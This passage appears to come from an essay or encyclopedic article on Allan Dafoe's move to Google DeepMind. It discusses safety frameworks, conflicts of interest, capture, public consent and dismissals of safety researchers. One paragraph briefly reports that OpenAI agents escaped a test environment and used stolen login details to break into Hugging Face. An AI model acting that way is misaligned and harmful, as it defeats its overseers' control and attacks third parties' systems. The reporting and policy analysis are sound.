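Wiblin put to Dafoe the broader objection that a company hoping to sell a model has an obvious conflict of interest in deciding how dangerous it is, so an outside body should make at least some of those decisions. He added that AI companies, except perhaps Meta, said they wanted binding rules but had not yet lobbied for any particular law that would truly restrict them. He thought many people would trust them more if they did.

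Dafoe agreed that companies shouldn't decide alone, and thought governments, independent evaluators and non-profits should all have a role. He described the framework as Google's "first best guess" at what future rules might look like. He wanted companies' separate frameworks to converge on one industry standard that balanced safety with innovation. He cited Google's part in founding the Frontier Model Forum, where the leading developers discuss such standards, and said his team had helped to set up a fund for safety research.

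He thought Wiblin had put the point about binding rules too starkly. Google had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, and he was impressed by how seriously staff took them. They listed every promise, spelled out what it meant and assigned people to carry it out. He also mentioned that Google was taking part in talks on the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. He said the framework was a form of "proto-regulation", not "cheap talk", and could later constrain the whole industry.

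This is a better reply to the charge that the commitments are empty than to Wiblin's main complaint. A company can keep its voluntary promises and still oppose laws that would make them compulsory. Google's participation in talks on a European code doesn't show whether it argued for stricter or weaker rules. Dafoe named no binding law that Google had asked for, and he was speaking as its employee.

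His prediction about a common standard has held up better. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found rules on accountability in the policies of twelve companies. Eight of them, including Google DeepMind, set conditions for halting development. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among its members on the main thresholds for cyberattacks and how to test for them. These are agreements among companies about their own conduct, but a 2025 California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is close to what Dafoe meant by proto-regulation. Other companies had published frameworks before Google did, so his team can claim only part of the credit.

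More outsiders now test Google's models, though Google still makes the final decision on whether to release them. The report on Argon covers independent testing for cyberattack, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Hassabis's ideas on testing frontier models appear on the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started. Its front page does not list Dafoe as an author, so any influence he had on those ideas is not visible. The institute says its essays are not Google's official view, so the company has not committed itself to them.

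## Outside views on researchers who join AI companies

Outsiders have published very little about Dafoe's own move. In the most direct comment, left under GovAI's 2021 announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, a reader objected that a co-leader on DeepMind's payroll would have a conflict of interest over regulation. In an exchange that continued into 2022, the reader also claimed that Alphabet was obliged to maximise its share price, but withdrew the claim after looking into it. By the reader's rough count, shares held mainly by Alphabet's founders and early investors carried about 61% of the votes, so a few people could in principle put other aims first. The reader also found that Alphabet requires senior vice presidents to own at least $6 million of its stock, to align their interests more closely with those of shareholders. Dafoe wasn't that senior, but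 Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, holds that rank.

GovAI published a policy on conflicts of interest and said it took no money from private companies. A reader welcomed this but also wanted a ban on future corporate funding, because even the hope of such money could influence research. GovAI now lists Dafoe only as an affiliate, so the question matters less for GovAI than it did. Much more has been written on whether people who worry about AI should work for the companies that build it.

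### What insiders can do

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that interviewed Dafoe, calls jobs at these companies an important option whose effects are hard to assess. Much of the work on safety, security and company policy happens inside these firms. Staff there have better models, more computing power and more information than outsiders, and can talk to the people who will have to follow the policies they write. The charity thinks someone in a role aimed at reducing risk can do good even if the company as a whole is making things more dangerous.

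It also argues that a responsible company could improve the whole industry, for example by testing its own models and warning others of what it finds. The best example it gives is Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", which seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies the next year. This suggests that safety staff at one company can affect what others do, and that Google might have published something like its Frontier Safety Framework even if Dafoe had stayed at Oxford.

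Dafoe joined DeepMind mainly to advise decision makers, but the charity 80,000 Hours writes that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason you take a role there". It treats such influence as a bonus for people who have some other way of doing good. This advice is sensible for most applicants, who have never met the chief executive, but it applies less well to Dafoe, who was already advising two of DeepMind's founders.

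The charity 80,000 Hours has particular doubts about governance staff at AI companies. It thinks they often do useful work, but warns that they have a conflict of interest because they help companies shape the rules for themselves and their competitors. The charity has its own connection to the industry, since Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. When 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) announced a revised version of the advice under the same title, they wrote that events of the previous year had made them more concerned about these jobs.

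The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more guarded defence of joining when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it writing about the risks of advanced AI. At Anthropic he was to help design the document that describes how the company's model, Claude, should behave. He thought his background suited the task, and he wanted to see up close how companies develop AI. He also thought the world was probably better off with Anthropic than without it, but he didn't think his decision depended on this, because a person can sometimes do good work inside a harmful institution.

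Carlsmith thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He believes no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any of them to try. In his view, the only good reason for a company to try is that someone else may do it anyway. But he doesn't think it follows that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally, or that nobody worried about safety should work there. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when this would cost it a lot of business.

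Dafoe listed no such reservations about DeepMind when he explained his move. He was answering interview questions after several years at the company, while Carlsmith wrote a long essay before starting his job. Still, outsiders can't tell which parts of DeepMind's conduct Dafoe supports or what might make him leave, whereas Carlsmith's essay covers both for his own employer.

### Speeding up the technology

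The main argument against joining is that most jobs at an AI company help it build more powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe. 80,000 Hours considers this a very strong argument and applies it to sales, fundraising and personnel work as well as to research. It makes an exception for many safety roles. Safety work can also speed up AI, because customers prefer a model that does what they ask, but the charity guesses that much of it still reduces risk overall. It adds that slower progress now could lead to faster and more dangerous progress later, if computing power keeps growing in the meantime and developers then use it all.

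Some critics reject the exception for safety staff. They argue that most safety work at these companies either helps the next product or gives the company an excuse to continue, while the hardest problems remain unsolved. They point out that developers can use even a test for dangerous abilities as a target for improving a model.

This criticism has some merit when applied to the kind of testing that Dafoe oversaw. The methods used to bring out a model's best performance in tests are also useful to product developers. But without the tests, a company would know less about the dangers of the models it releases, and it would probably find the same methods anyway. The criticism is stronger if test results mainly reassure people and rarely delay a release. Google does not publish most of its evidence on whether this happens there.

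### Capture

Capture happens when people or bodies meant to judge an industry come to serve its interests. It doesn't require bribery or bad faith. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, made an early version of the argument about AI in her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*. She argued that modern AI research depends on data and computing power controlled by a few companies, which gives those companies influence over university research too. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares the technology industry's relations with universities to those of the tobacco industry. The reader who objected to Dafoe's two roles recommended an interview about that paper.

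Both works are mainly about universities, so they also give reason to doubt that Dafoe would have been fully independent had he stayed at Oxford. An outside institute that needs access to a company's models, or wants its staff to find jobs there, has some reason not to offend the company. But a company usually has less power over outside researchers than over its employees, whom it can dismiss.

An insider's views may also change for reasons that have little to do with evidence. The charity 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues can gradually persuade a new employee to take the risks less seriously, and that high pay makes it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours advises people who take these jobs to keep friends outside the company, save money and be ready to quit.

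As a precaution, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that it would approve only what he wrote about his work there, and that he could otherwise publish freely in his own name. But he decided to accept shares in the company for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom. Readers objected that someone who helps to judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. One Anthropic employee replied that shares affected their judgement far less than their friends, their secure job and the feeling of having inside knowledge. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. If the employee is right, refusing shares would remove only a small part of the problem.

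Another danger is that governance staff decide which questions everyone else discusses. Researchers who study corporate influence call this agenda-setting. A critic could say that the framework Dafoe called "proto-regulation" lets Google choose which of its own risks regulators look at. The framework leaves out structural risks, for example. Dafoe said openly that governments must deal with those, so there is no sign that he was hiding them. But if lawmakers start from the companies' frameworks, they may give less attention to what the frameworks omit.

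Each expert who joins an AI company also leaves one fewer outside to judge it. Carlsmith accepted that Anthropic already employed a worrying share of the people who work on AI safety, which could make them think alike and discourage them from criticising the company. He joined anyway because he thought that particular job suited him better than working elsewhere. Anyone who gets a good offer could reason the same way, and if most of them do, the companies will end up employing most of the experts.

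### The public's consent

In the 2025 interview, Wiblin told Dafoe about an objection he had heard from supporters of the campaign group Pause AI. They believe that research on advanced AI exposes everyone to a possible disaster, but that nobody has properly asked the public whether to go ahead. At the least, they would want Congress or Parliament to decide that the benefits exceed the risks. People in other countries face the same danger and have even less say.

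Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that companies should take such worries seriously, and that the remedy was partly education and partly better governance. He said companies should also make sure that people see the benefits, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. He recalled proposals from the 1960s or 1970s for citizen juries, in which a representative group of people would be paid to learn about a technology and then advise on its use, and mentioned newer experiments with citizens' assemblies. He didn't accept that companies were proceeding without any democratic involvement, since democracies also have a free press, non-profits, regulators and government institutes that study AI safety. He thought it important that groups like Pause AI find the most productive ways to take part, and said that companies could not settle alone which safeguards powerful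 models need.

Most of Dafoe's answer addresses a weaker complaint than the one Wiblin described. The press and non-profits let people object, but the campaigners want companies to have to wait for the public's decision. AlphaFold's benefits give the public a reason to consent, but they don't show that anyone asked for that consent. Citizen juries come closest to what the campaigners want, but Dafoe did not suggest that Google should stop if a jury told it to. He also said nothing specific about people in countries without a frontier developer.

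He could have replied that societies rarely vote on a technology before anyone develops it, and that requiring a vote would have blocked many useful technologies. The campaigners would answer that few technologies could kill everyone. So the disagreement about consent depends heavily on how large the risk is, and someone who shares Carlsmith's estimate has good reason to want a vote.

Some people who work for AI companies still side with the campaigners. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Carlsmith supports a global ban of the right kind, but when a reader asked, he had not signed because he wanted to think more about what sort of public support to require.

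### What happens to people who move

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), a study of technical researchers by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, found a growing net flow of AI researchers from universities to companies, especially from elite universities to firms such as Google. More influential researchers were more likely to move. Compared with staying, moving increased their influence at first, as measured by citations, but the gain shrank the longer they worked in industry. That fits the worry that companies gradually take good research out of public view.

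We can learn little about governance staff from citations. Much of Dafoe's job is giving advice that he never meant to publish, so his citations could drop because Google had silenced him or because he was busy doing what he was hired to do. Citations also don't measure whether someone's advice improved a company's decisions.

Other GovAI careers are closer to Dafoe's case, though there are too few to prove much. Leung went from OpenAI to the British government's AI Safety Institute. Dafoe mentioned her jobs with evident pride but didn't discuss why she took them. People who study corporate influence regard movement between industry and government as a risk in itself, and recommend checks for conflicts of interest and better pay for regulators. But a government that wants to test frontier models needs staff who know how companies build them. 80,000 Hours worries that governments may distrust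 applicants from AI companies, though Leung's appointment shows that they don't always.

Miles Brundage, whom Dafoe also named as having passed through GovAI, left OpenAI in October 2024 after about six years. He said he wanted to be less biased and freer to publish, and he planned to work on AI policy outside the industry. Dafoe thought he could give better advice if he saw a company's decisions from inside, while Brundage had seen them for years and decided that independence was now worth more. Both could be right, because an insider probably learns the most in the first few years and can use that knowledge outside for some time afterwards. If so, the case for staying weakens over time unless the person's influence keeps growing.

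### Whether insiders can dissent

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how far safety staff can disagree with their employer. Tech Times UK reported on 2 October that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (*OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company responded publicly.

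In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The open letter said he had taken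 care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before its short-term interests. The three feared a "chilling" effect on other employees, as Dent also reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers have reputations to defend, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets. But safety staff who work with evaluators and rival companies have to share some information, and their employer decides afterwards whether they shared too much. Even if OpenAI was justified, its employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, because they don't know exactly what the three researchers did wrong.

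The case concerns OpenAI, and Google may treat its staff differently. At Google DeepMind, Alex Turner openly argued against the company's agreement with the Department of War, failed to change the decision, and resigned. Critics of joining add that an employee who goes public can usually do so only once, and that junior staff may never see the most important information. The second problem matters less for Dafoe because he is senior.

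### Where the two sides disagree

Many people on both sides think that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. They disagree most about whether insiders change companies' decisions. Supporters of joining point to the access insiders have, while critics point to commercial pressure. Examples of companies adopting cheap safeguards won't settle the question, because the companies might have adopted them anyway. It would be better evidence if a company delayed a profitable model or gave up a contract because its own safety staff asked it to. Dafoe has given no such example from Google.

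They also disagree about what the public concludes from an expert's presence. A company that employs the founder of an independent research centre looks more responsible, whether or not it listens to him. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by publishing his disagreements, though many more people will hear that he works at Anthropic than will read them. But colleagues may take an insider's warning more seriously because they know the speaker would lose money too. The public is harder to convince, since many people assume that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products.

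The remaining disagreement is about who would take the job otherwise. Some people defend working on powerful AI by saying that another applicant would do the same work. 80,000 Hours finds this unconvincing, because companies try to hire the best applicant and are short of talent, and because it is usually wrong to do harm even if someone else would do it instead. For safety jobs, being easy to replace is a reason not to join, since the person would add little. GovAI grew quickly under Garfinkel, so Dafoe turned out to be replaceable there. DeepMind's founders already knew and trusted Dafoe, and whether the company could have found someone else as good depends on how much that trust made them listen to him.
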